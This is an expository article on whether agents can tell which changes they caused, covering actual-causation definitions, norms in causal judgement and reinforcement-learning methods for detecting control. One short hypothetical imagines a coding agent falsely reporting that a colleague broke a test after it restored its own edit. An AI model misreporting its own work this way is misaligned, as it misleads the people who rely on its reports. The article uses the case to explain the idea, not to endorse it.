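# Do agents know which changes in the world they themselves caused

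## What it means to know that a change was one's own doing

Causal self-attribution is an agent's judgement that its own action did, or did not, produce a particular change in the world. People often make such judgements, as when a driver hears a new rattle and wonders whether hitting the last pothole caused it. Artificial agents face the same problem, because their environments also change for reasons unrelated to their actions. Research on it draws on the philosophy of causation, statistics, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward) and, more recently, tests of agents that run on language models.

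Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a web service give up sooner when its database is slow to reply. The agent opens a configuration file and lowers the time limit from 30 seconds to 5. Meanwhile, a colleague commits a change to the code that queries the database, and a scheduled job deletes log files more than a week old. The agent then runs the project's tests, and one that passed an hour earlier fails. Which of these changes, including the test failure, did the agent cause?

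The order of events doesn't settle whether the agent's edit caused the failure. In one version of the story (the deleted-log version), the failing test replays a session from an old log file that the scheduled job has deleted, so the test would have failed whatever the agent had written in the configuration. In another (the slow-query version), the test sends a query that used to take 2 seconds but takes 8 after the colleague's change. The failure needed both changes, because the slower query would have finished within the old limit and the original query within the new one. A clear error message might show which version happened, but an agent that attends only to what came before the failure will treat them alike, since its edit preceded the failure in both.

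### Agents, environments and logs

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Everything outside the agent is its environment. The state of the environment is how things are there at a given moment. In the example, it includes the contents of every file, the commits in the repository and the processes running on the machine. An action is something the agent does to the environment, such as writing to a file, and an observation is information about the state that reaches the agent, such as the text a command prints. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes it as a sequence of decision rules that choose actions from the history of what the agent has perceived and decided. Actions and observations form a loop, in which actions change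 the environment that later observations come from, and those observations shape the next action. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a digital agent mainly changes information, for instance by editing files, though some other system may turn those changes into physical ones.

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program around it, the harness. When the model's text includes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning. The execution log is the part of the transcript that lists the commands the agent ran and the results it received. In the example, the log includes the edit and the failed test, but it includes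 the colleague's commit and the scheduled deletion only if the agent ran a command that displayed them. The log is therefore good evidence of what the agent did but much weaker evidence of why the test failed.

The two missing events are exogenous changes, meaning changes that no action of the agent influences. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of test tasks from Meta for language-model agents, deliberately includes such changes in its environments while the agent works, whereas earlier tests were static or advanced only when the agent acted. It can be hard to establish whether a change is exogenous. If the colleague rewrote the query because of a note the agent had posted that morning, for example, the commit was partly the agent's doing.

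An agent can learn to predict its environment without learning which changes it caused. Many reinforcement learners acquire a model that forecasts the next state from the current state and the action. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that without an explicitly causal model it is awkward to separate the agent's influence from changes that other things produce. For example, a model can correctly predict that the old logs will be gone after the edit without representing whether the edit removed them.

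### Observing, intervening and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort causal questions into three layers, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. In their example of doing, a driver asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident. In their example of imagining, the driver asks afterwards whether the hard braking prevented one.

The coding agent can encounter observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The project's history might show that tests fail more often when the time limit is low. This observation may mislead, because developers may lower the limit when the database is already having problems, and those problems may be what makes the tests fail. An intervention, which researchers write as do(limit = 5), sets the limit regardless of the usual reasons for changing it. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in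 this same run, with the same commit and the same missing logs, if the limit had stayed at 30.

A small model of a clinic, also from Bareinboim and colleagues, makes it possible to calculate how far the answers diverge. Patients' ages, rescaled, run evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Under A a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4. Under B they recover only if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ lies between 0 and 0.4. Take Δ = 0.2. Someone who merely watches the clinic sees no recoveries at all under A, because everyone who gets it is too old to recover under either treatment, and a recovery rate of 0.2/0.8 = 25% under B. Treatment B looks better. An agent that assigned the treatments itself, regardless of age, would find the reverse:

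P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.4, and P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.2.

We can also ask whether A would have worked for one patient who received B and did not recover. Lange and Kording set out the standard method in three steps: observe the outcome, infer the hidden facts of the case from it, then run the model again with those facts in place and the action changed. The hidden fact here is age. A patient who did not recover on B must have an age between 0.2 and 0.8, and A would have cured those between 0.2 and 0.4, so the chance that A would have cured this patient is one in three. A trial that assigned treatments at random would give the 40% and the 20% but not the answer for a single patient, because that depends on whether the two treatments help the same people. Someone who knew the patient's age could say whether A would have worked.

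### General knowledge and knowledge of one case

"Deleting files frees disk space" is a general causal claim, while "My deletion broke this build" is about a single case. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) draws the same contrast between "drowsy driving causes crashes" and "the drought caused the famine". Philosophers call the first kind type or general causation and the second token, singular or actual causation. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

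General and single-case causal claims call for different evidence. According to *From Type to Token* (2026), statistical regularities across populations support a general claim, whereas verifying a single-case claim, if this is possible at all, depends on what would have happened to that particular event under other conditions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) distinguishes whether smoking raises the chance of lung cancer from whether a father's thirty years of smoking caused his own cancer. According to the paper, mathematicians have precisely defined general causation but have not yet found a universal definition of single-case causation.

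Judging what caused a particular event still always takes some general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't settle the question. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* explains this with the example of deciding whether a marksman's shot killed the victim, which requires more than knowing about bullets and bodies. Likewise, if the coding agent knows that short time limits make tests fail, it has a plausible but wrong explanation in the deleted-log version. It needs facts about the case: which file the test reads, when that file disappeared, and what removed it. It could also restore the old limit and rerun the test, which would fail again in the deleted-log version but pass in the slow-query version. This rerun is a new intervention on a slightly later state of the world, so it can stand in for the counterfactual only if nothing else that matters has changed in between.

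Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction. In *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, Hunter (2015) reads the philosopher Donald Davidson as holding that anyone who acts intentionally must have two beliefs. When I turn on the light, I have a general belief that turning it on would illuminate the room, which I could hold without ever touching a switch. I also believe that this particular act will illuminate the room, and this singular belief is my awareness of what I am doing. Acts also have unintended effects. In an example of Davidson's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar. The person did alert the burglar, but not intentionally. Likewise, the coding agent in the slow-query version meant to shorten a wait and unintentionally helped break a test.

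*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) argues that a learning agent that knows what caused a particular outcome can focus its exploration on the causal relations involved and spend less time on the rest of the environment. This knowledge also provides a check on the agent's conduct, since some of the causes identified are unwanted, such as "I caused injury to this person".

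### Six questions about one failed test

"What did the agent cause?" runs together several questions that an agent might have to answer about a change.

| Question | Notion | What bears on it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Could I affect this? | Control | Whether the agent's tools and permissions reach the thing that changed |
| Did I affect it this time? | Cause | Whether the test would have passed had the agent left the limit alone |
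| Was that action mine at all? | Authorship | Which person or program issued the edit |
| Did it earn the result? | Credit | The reward to expect after this action, compared with the reward to expect otherwise |
| How much of the outcome am I responsible for? | Responsibility | The causes, and what each party intended and knew |
| Do I report it truly? | Report | Whether the agent's message matches the log and the files |

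An agent can know that it was able to make a change and still be wrong about whether it did. Suppose the coding agent has permission to delete old logs and knows that it could have removed the file that the test needed, but the scheduled job removed it. If the agent concludes that it deleted the file just because it was able to, it will wrongly blame itself.

Some methods for detecting control can, by design, show only whether an agent has influence in a situation, not which of its actions were causes. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) introduces a measure of whether a robot can influence an object from its present position. The paper describes an arm that is close to an object and moves away from it. A different movement would have touched the object, so if a cause is anything that would have made a difference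 had it been otherwise, moving away also counts as a cause of where the object ends up. Every action open to the arm at that moment counts as a cause in the same way, so Seitzer and colleagues conclude that their method cannot identify which individual actions were causes.

Conversely, an agent that doesn't know time limits affect tests might restore the old limit on a hunch, see the test pass, and so learn that its edit mattered this time.

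Authorship is distinct from both. If the colleague uses the agent's account to make the configuration edit, the agent may correctly trace the failure to that edit but wrongly conclude that it made the edit itself, because the account name matches. Language models can also mistake text for their own, because other people can write text into a model's reply as if the model had produced it, a practice known as prefill.

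Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a later reward. An agent can know what it changed and still get this wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for faster builds might reword a comment in the code just before a scheduled job frees some disk space and the build speeds up. The agent may correctly record that it changed only the comment, but if its learning rule strengthens whatever came before a reward, it will go on rewording comments. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) presents a common method of credit assignment as a causal comparison. The method takes the total reward expected after action a in state s, written Q(s,a), and subtracts the total expected from that state under the agent's usual behaviour, V(s). The difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage, an estimate of the action's effect on total reward.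 If nothing the agent might have done would have changed the build time, the true advantage of rewording the comment is zero, however fast the build was.

In the slow-query version, two parties contributed to the failure, but knowing this does not settle how responsibility should be divided between them. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tries to identify which actions caused a given event when each agent in a group sees only part of the situation. Lange and Kording note that credit and blame among people also depend on what individuals intended and what they knew when they acted. If the colleague had read the agent's note about the new limit and committed the slow query anyway, most people would shift blame towards the colleague, even though the causes of the failure would be the same.

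An agent's report can be wrong even if it did everything else correctly. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The coding agent might restore the old limit, see the test pass, and write in its summary that the colleague broke the test.

### What "know" means for an agent

An agent knows that it caused a change when it has correct information to that effect and uses it to guide what it does or reports. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents for hallucination, applies a similar standard when an agent has just taken an action that changed nothing. The agent gets two points if its reasoning acknowledges this and its behaviour adapts, one point if it never mentions the failure but acts suitably, for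 example by trying again, and none if it carries on as though the action had worked. The one-point score matters because an agent can use information without putting it into words.

One correct answer is weak evidence that an agent knows what it caused. A coding agent that blames its latest edit for every failure will be partly right in the slow-query version, and one that always writes "unrelated to my change" will be right in the deleted-log version. A better test is to keep the agent's actions the same, vary what happened, and see whether its response changes. An agent that knows what it caused would recover the missing file in the deleted-log version and reconsider the time limit in the slow-query version.

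In the sense of "know" used here, an agent can know that it caused a change wherever its information comes from. An agent that has to read its own execution log to find out which file it edited, and then acts on what it reads, knows which file it edited. This sense is less demanding than that of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose view Hunter compares with Davidson's. She held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observation or inference.

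## When a change counts as caused by an action

Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, the agent's edit and the colleague's commit both count as causes of the failure in the slow-query version of the coding agent's story, but the edit does not count as a cause in the deleted-log version.

The but-for test is rarely wrong when it identifies a cause, but it can miss causes. Suppose two agents, A and B, both try to delete the same file. A's command arrives first and deletes it. B's arrives a second later and returns an error. The test doesn't count A's command as a cause of the deletion, because B would have deleted the file if A had done nothing. Philosophers call this preemption: one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it.

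The two deletions can also take effect together, for instance if each agent adds the file to a list and a clean-up job removes everything listed. In this case, called overdetermination, the file would be deleted even if only one agent had listed it. By the but-for test, then, neither agent's request caused the deletion, although nobody else asked for it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) evaluates its method for finding causes on preemption and overdetermination, which it treats as the two basic patterns.

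### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The most influential attempt to repair the but-for test is a definition of causality that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The definition applies to a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) compares these equations to assignment statements in a program, in which the variables on the right determine the value of the variable on the left, but not the other way round.

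In the preemption case, let A = 1 if agent A sends its command and B = 1 if agent B does. Let RA = 1 if A's command removes the file, RB = 1 if B's command removes it, and G = 1 if the file is gone. The equations are:

- RA = A
- RB = 1 if B = 1 and RA = 0, and otherwise 0
- G = 1 if RA = 1 or RB = 1, and otherwise 0

An event X = x (or several such events together) is an actual cause of an outcome under the 2015 definition if it meets three conditions:

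- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: there is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC2.

AC1 rules out causes that never occurred. AC3 rules out irrelevant details, so if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing did not. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) explains AC2, the most important condition, as requiring that a cause be a but-for cause conditional on some fact that actually holds.

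In the preemption case, that fact is RB = 0, meaning that B's command did not remove the file. If we hold this fixed and suppose that A sent nothing, neither command removes the file, so it survives, and A's command meets AC2. No such fact exists for B's command. If we suppose that B sent nothing, A's command still removes the file, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. So A caused the deletion and B did not, which matches common sense.

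This result depends on having RA and RB in the model. With only A, B and G, the model would contain one equation, G = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and the two agents would be interchangeable. Agents with execution logs may be able to get the missing information easily, because B's log contains an error message where A's contains a success. An agent that ignored this difference could not tell preemption from a tie.

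When the deletions do land together, the shorter model is the natural one. If A had sent nothing, B's request would still have deleted the file, and holding that request fixed doesn't change the result. The same is true with the agents swapped. Only changing both requests would save the file, so under the 2015 definition the cause is the pair, A = 1 and B = 1, and each request is only part of a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each request as a cause by itself, because they let us suppose that B sent nothing while we test whether A made a difference. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) also treats it as intuitive that each of two overdetermining events is a cause.

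Halpern shows that the 2015 definition can count each request as a full cause if the model includes extra variables. Three variables record whether the file was deleted through A's request alone, through B's alone, or through both. Because both requests were sent, the first two are 0. If they are held at 0 and A sends nothing, the file survives, so A's request is a full cause, and the same reasoning applies to B's. If we add only the variable for "B's request alone", however, A's request is a cause and B's is not even part of one. Adding only the variable for "A's request alone" reverses the result. Halpern regards this as a strength, arguing that someone who puts a mechanism in the model evidently cares about it. But two agents could therefore each model the same deletion, apply the same definition correctly, and disagree about which of them caused it.

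No definition of causation is generally accepted. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. Beckers examines seven definitions that the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed since 2020. He proves that the latest is equivalent to an earlier one, which they had presented as a different kind of theory. He also argues that they have changed their minds about what separates preemption from a switch that sends a train to the same station by another track. *Counterfactual Spaces* notes that some philosophers now argue for several definitions instead of one.

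### Compared with what?

AC2 requires that some other value of X would have made a difference. An agent deciding whether to delete a file has only one alternative, but most agents choose among many actions. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2022) consider which alternative action a reinforcement learner should compare its own with when working out which changes it controls.

If an action can be compared with any alternative the agent could have taken, far too much counts as caused. An agent standing beside a box would count as causing the box to stay put, because it could have pushed the box and moved it. Likewise, every movement of the robot arm described earlier counted as a cause of where a nearby object ended up.

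Comparing the action with doing nothing solves the box case. An agent standing beside a box is doing nothing, so the two courses of events are identical and the agent has caused no change. But suppose the agent stands beside a bomb when it could have walked away, and the bomb explodes and injures the agent. The comparison again shows no difference, which implies that the agent caused none of its own injury. By this test, an agent that does nothing can never cause anything. Designers who penalise agents for side effects have to make a similar choice of comparison when they pick a baseline.

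Corcoll and colleagues prefer to compare what the action did with what normally happens, which they measure by an average:

controlled effect of an action = effect of the action − average effect over the agent's actions.

The advantage function similarly subtracts an average, but from expected reward rather than changes in the world. Corcoll and colleagues used their measure to train a neural network to identify the effects an agent controls.

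We can test the measure on the bomb example. Suppose the agent is equally likely to stand still, step closer or flee. It loses one unit of health if it stands still or steps closer, and none if it flees. The average change in health is (−1 − 1 + 0)/3 = −2/3.

| Action | Change in health | Would some other action have changed this? | Difference from standing still | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
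| Stand still | −1 | Yes | 0 | −1/3 |
| Step closer | −1 | Yes | 0 | −1/3 |
| Flee | 0 | Yes | +1 | +2/3 |

The average does make standing still a cause of the injury, but only of a third of it. Corcoll and colleagues write that the measure attributes only the change of position to an agent that flees, but their formula also gives fleeing +2/3 for health, even though the agent's health did not change.

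The formula and the description would nearly agree if the agent almost always fled. If it flees with probability p and the average is weighted accordingly, the normal change in health is −(1 − p), so fleeing gets a credit of 1 − p and standing still gets −p. For an agent that flees 99 times in 100, fleeing gets only 0.01 and standing still gets −0.99, which is close to what most people would say. But for a reckless agent that flees once in 100, standing still gets only −0.01. Because the formula compares each action with the agent's usual behavior, this agent appears to have caused almost none of its injuries.

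Using the average doesn't fully solve the problem with the box either. If one of three equally likely actions would push the box forward one step, the normal movement is a third of a step, so an agent that stands still gets −1/3 even though the box never moved. Adding more actions that leave the box alone brings this figure closer to zero but never to zero, so someone would have to decide how small an effect to ignore.

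### What people treat as normal

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the reckless agent shows that these can differ widely. Human causal judgements seem to depend on both. In a 2008 experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

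Both acts pass the but-for test, since a pen would have remained on the desk if either person had not taken one. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports that people nevertheless judged them differently. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their average agreement was 5.2 that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a replication by other researchers that found a smaller gap, 4.05 against 2.51. When those researchers changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing in both stories.

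People give higher causal ratings to whoever or whatever broke a norm even when nobody deserves blame for the result, which suggests that they aren't just using the word "caused" to express blame. Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories of this kind. In one, a doctor and a pharmacist both have to sign for a drug. Hospital policy forbids its use for the patient's condition, but the doctor signs anyway and the patient recovers. People gave 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's. In another, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at once, when only the black one is supposed to. The red wire got 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy gave higher ratings but showed the same pattern.

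Blame cannot easily explain the result for the wires. But the doctor's rating is just below the middle of the scale, so the study is better evidence that norms affect which of two factors people prefer to call a cause than that breaking a norm is enough to make something a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe think this preference is useful because it picks out as causes the things that it would make most sense to change. Changing either wire would have prevented the short circuit, but an electrician who moves the red wire back to where it belongs is less likely to create new problems than one who moves the black wire.

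Halpern and Hitchcock add this idea to the 2005 definition. They rank possible courses of events by how normal they are, and an imagined alternative can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The more normal that alternative is, the more readily people should call something a cause. In the slow-query version, suppose the team has a rule that every query must finish within 5 seconds. An alternative with a fast query would then be more normal than what happened, so the colleague's commit would be the better candidate. If the team instead had a rule against limits below 10 seconds, the better candidate would be the agent's edit.

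We also get more plausible verdicts about the bomb and the box if we rank fleeing from a bomb above standing by it, and leaving a box alone above pushing it. Standing still is then a cause of the injury, but fleeing is not a cause of the agent's unchanged health, and standing beside the box is not a cause of the box staying where it is. Philosophers disagree about when omissions are causes. If a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers in hot weather and they die, some hold that the neighbour caused the flowers' death, some that only the weather did, and some that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce each position by changing the ranking and keeping the same equations.

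### Agents that respond to one another

Taking normality into account does not fix every case. In an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice of the water as a cause of death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, the victim would have lived if the antidote had been there too. Yet the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. If we add that an assassin who watches the bodyguard would not normally choose the drink with the antidote, the definition yields no causes at all, not even the poisoning.

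Under the paper's new rule, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information in the imagined alternative. This matters for any agent that would try again. Suppose an agent deletes a file at one step and would have deleted it at the next step if it had still been there. Saving the file would require changing what the agent did at both steps, so a strict but-for definition says the cause consists of deleting the file and then not deleting it. But the agent left the file alone at the second step only because it was already gone, so the new rule excludes that step from the cause.

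Such cases are common when agents take turns. In the paper's simulations of a card game, Goofspiel, the agents took 12 actions in all. In most games, at least two of those actions broke the rule about information under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and at least three did under the but-for definition. The choice of definition can also change how much responsibility each agent bears.

### Does normality bring values into the facts?

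Many people expect causation to be a matter of fact. But if whether the professor caused the problem depends on a rule about pens, then changing the rule would seem to change what caused the problem, and people with different moral views could disagree about causes without either being mistaken about the events. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the worry that appealing to normality could make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent, and vague.

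They accept that actual causation has these features but deny that this is a problem. In their view, the causal structure is objective. It consists of the equations that describe what would happen under each intervention. Once we have chosen suitable variables, there is a right answer about those equations, and norms cannot alter it. But we use judgements of actual causation to assign responsibility for an outcome after the event, so it is unsurprising that they depend on norms. People can also give reasons for and against a particular choice of what is normal, as lawyers do.

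McDonald's reply in *Norms in Actual Causation* concedes less. It holds that one thing causes another only relative to a set of alternatives. The professor caused the problem relative to the alternative in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant caused it relative to the alternative in which only the professor takes one. On this view, both claims are true whatever the department's rules are. The rules affect only which set of alternatives people have in mind when they ask what caused the problem.

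McDonald's view fits artificial agents well because it separates what an agent can find out by experiment from what somebody has to tell it. An agent can rerun a program to learn whether a different action would have changed the result, but it can't learn from a rerun which alternative its user cares about. Some instructions won't settle that either. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm can help identify a cause only if we can tell who broke it before we know what caused what. A rule about who may take pens meets this condition, but "don't cause problems" does not. Likewise, an agent told only "don't break the build" cannot use that instruction to work out whether it broke the build.

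Whether an action caused a change therefore depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In the slow-query version, the agent lowered the limit from 30 seconds to 5 and the query took 8. Choosing 5 seconds caused the failure if the alternative was 30, but not if it was 6, because the query would have overrun that limit too. The developer had asked for a shorter wait, so the most useful comparison may be with 10 seconds, which would have followed the instruction and still let the query finish. Anyone testing whether an agent knows what it caused has to tell it which comparison they mean.

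## Finding out which parts of the world an agent can affect

Control is easier to define than causation in a single case. A feature of the world is controllable if setting the agent's action differently would change the feature's future distribution. One action that makes a difference is enough, so the definition doesn't depend on choosing the right alternative for comparison. An agent standing beside a box it could push has control over the box's position even while it leaves the box alone.

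In practice, an agent usually starts with a screen of pixels or a column of sensor readings and has to work out which pixels or readings it can affect.

### Locating oneself on the screen

A game might have four identical figures, only one of which obeys the player. Every turn, each of the other three steps in one of four directions at random, so it has a one in four chance of matching the player's press and a one in 16 chance of matching two in a row. The player can usually tell which figure is theirs after a few presses.

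*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* gives language models a similar problem, in which they must reach a goal in a grid world without knowing in advance which entity they control. People first find out which entity they are and then head for the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did this almost optimally, but o4-mini did not. The paper links o3's improvement over o4-mini to more advanced training methods, such as backtracking, but the three models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the cause.

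Psychologists use the term contingency awareness for an infant's recognition that some events depend on what the infant does. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave reinforcement learners a version of it for Atari video games. In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and the cars move regardless. The method relies on inverse dynamics, which means guessing the action from its results. A model receives two successive frames of the game and guesses which action the agent took between them:

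1. A neural network divides each frame into a 9 × 9 grid and computes a set of features for every cell.
2. From a cell's features, and how they have changed since the last frame, a second network scores each possible action.
3. A third network gives every cell a weight. The weights add up to 1, and most of them are zero.
4. The model adds up the cells' scores, multiplied by their weights, and converts the totals into a probability for each action.
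5. Training adjusts all three networks to raise the probability of the action that the agent really took.

The frames don't need human labels, because the agent has a record of its own actions. Training shifts the weight towards the chicken's cell, which is much more useful than a cell containing a car for working out which button the agent pressed. The cell with the most weight then gives an estimate of the agent's position.

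Sometimes no cell shows which action the agent took. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game in which points are rare, the buttons do nothing while the character is mid-jump. Choi and colleagues therefore added a term that spreads the weights out when the model cannot predict the action. They also trained the prediction from each cell separately, so that the model keeps learning when it puts its weight on the wrong cells.

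The estimate was typically one or two cells away from the character's true position. The error rose when the agent entered a new room and soon fell again. Choi and colleagues then rewarded the agent for visiting places it had rarely been, with a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this raised the score of a standard learning algorithm from 13 to 6,635. An agent that received its true location from the game's memory scored 6,600, so the estimate was accurate enough for that game. But in *Private Eye*, the agent scored 5,316 with the estimated location and 24,296 with the true one. The agent also counted visits separately for each room and points total, so knowing its position was only part of what helped it.

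### Pushed boxes and distant lights

When an agent moves right and pushes a box, its movement is enough to identify the action. Corcoll and colleagues point out that an inverse dynamics model therefore doesn't need to attend to the box as well. The model is trained only to identify the action, so it may miss much of what the action changed.

One remedy is to trace effects outwards from the avatar. In *Mega-Reward*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct control from latent control, which acts through something else. In *Breakout*, the player directly controls a bar, the bar deflects a ball, and the ball breaks bricks. Song and colleagues find the bar with the method of Choi and colleagues. They then train a second model to predict each region of the next frame from the regions of the current one, weighting each current region by how informative it is. To find how much an earlier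 action controls the ball, they multiply the action's control over each region of the previous frame by that region's weight in predicting the ball, then add up the results. Repeating the calculation traces control from the bar to the ball and then to the bricks.

Song and colleagues rewarded agents for increasing their total control, without showing them the game's score. These agents averaged 225 points in *Breakout*, against 125 for agents rewarded for direct control alone, and did better in 15 of 18 games. But the weights measure how well one region predicts another. Two regions that respond to the same outside event could also predict each other, and the calculation would then count control over one as control over the other, even though neither affects the other.

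Corcoll and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their Controlled Effects Network predicts the change from the action, where inverse dynamics predicts the action from the change. It has two branches. The normal branch receives only the current frame, while the controlled branch also receives the action. Each predicts part of the difference between this frame and the next. If e is the actual difference, n the normal branch's prediction and c the controlled branch's, training minimises

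L = MSE(c + n, e) + α · MSE(n, e),

where MSE is the mean squared error and α sets the importance of the second term.

The first term makes the two predictions add up to what happened. With this term alone, the controlled branch could make the whole prediction, and the network would be an ordinary predictive model. The second term trains the normal branch to predict as much as it can without knowing the action. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average change over the actions in the training data. The controlled branch then has to predict the difference between what happened and that average, which is how Corcoll and colleagues proposed measuring a controlled effect. For instance, the normal branch predicts that a box will stay where it is, so the controlled branch has to predict the box's movement when the agent pushes it. A threshold then turns the controlled branch's output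 into a mask that marks each pixel as controlled or not.

The researchers trained the network on 500,000 random actions and tested it in four games. *Spiders* contains the agent and a spider that moves by itself. In *Clusters* the agent pushes coloured boxes, and in *Lights* it presses buttons that turn on lights some distance away. The fourth game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a skull also moves by itself.

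In one test, the researchers hid every changed pixel outside the mask and trained a classifier to use the remaining pixels to identify how each object had changed. A good mask should make this easy for objects the agent controls and hard for the others. The results below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a method's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

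| Game | Object | Does the agent control it? | Controlled Effects Network | Choi and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spiders* | Agent | Yes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| *Spiders* | Spider | No | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| *Clusters* | Agent | Yes | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| *Clusters* | Box | Yes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| *Lights* | Light | Yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Agent | Yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Skull | No | 0.19 | 0.20 |

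The rival model identified the agent's action correctly about 88% of the time, but its masks marked the wrong pixels, even in *Spiders*, which had no box for them to miss. An agent can therefore be good at recognising which action it took and still misidentify what that action changed.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rival method, which Choi and colleagues designed to mark patches of the image, not single pixels. Corcoll and colleagues suspect that the method's focus on very few patches explains its poor results, though spreading its attention more widely didn't help. They also tested an inverse dynamics model without the patches by training classifiers on its internal features. This model scored 0.77 for the boxes, against 0.95 for the Controlled Effects Network, and the two scored almost the same for the lights. Inverse dynamics models can therefore retain information about distant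 effects, even though their training doesn't require it.

A mask shows which parts of the world the agent's actions affect, but not which action affects which part. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) illustrates this with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp occasionally changes by itself, but much less often than when someone presses a switch. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing identifies the power as what that switch affects. The same comparison for the other switch identifies the colour.

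Their method learns to estimate the ratio

P(next state | state, action) / P(next state | state, doing nothing).

Any variable that the action doesn't affect has the same probability in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that this can recover the separate variables if each one responds to some action and certain other conditions hold. In three small games, the method recovered the controllable variables from pixels. But it needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, which some agents lack. For example, a moving car keeps moving when it stops steering.

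### When something else drives both

All these methods learn from records of what the agent did and what happened next, so their results depend on how the agent chose its actions. Corcoll and colleagues write that their network needs varied data for each action, ideally from an agent that acts at random.

An agent can't always tell what it affects by looking at which changes follow its actions most closely. For example, a heating system may switch itself on at dusk, when the streetlights also come on. The room's temperature depends on the heating, but also on the weather and open windows. In the system's records, the streetlights may therefore follow its actions more closely than the temperature does, even though the system has no effect on them.

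Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a mathematical version. A hidden cause C, such as the darkness outside, varies from moment to moment with mean 0 and variance 1. The other quantities are:

- the action, a = C + noise
- a variable that the action controls, s = βa + noise, measured one step later
- a distractor, meaning a variable the action doesn't affect, d = C + noise

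When β = 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1 in the action, 0.1 in the distractor and 1 in the controlled variable, the action correlates more strongly with the distractor (1/1.1 ≈ 0.91) than with the variable it controls (√(1.1/2.1) ≈ 0.72). Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, gives the same ranking, with 1.26 bits for the distractor and 0.54 for the controlled variable. Collecting more records would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the misleading ranking.

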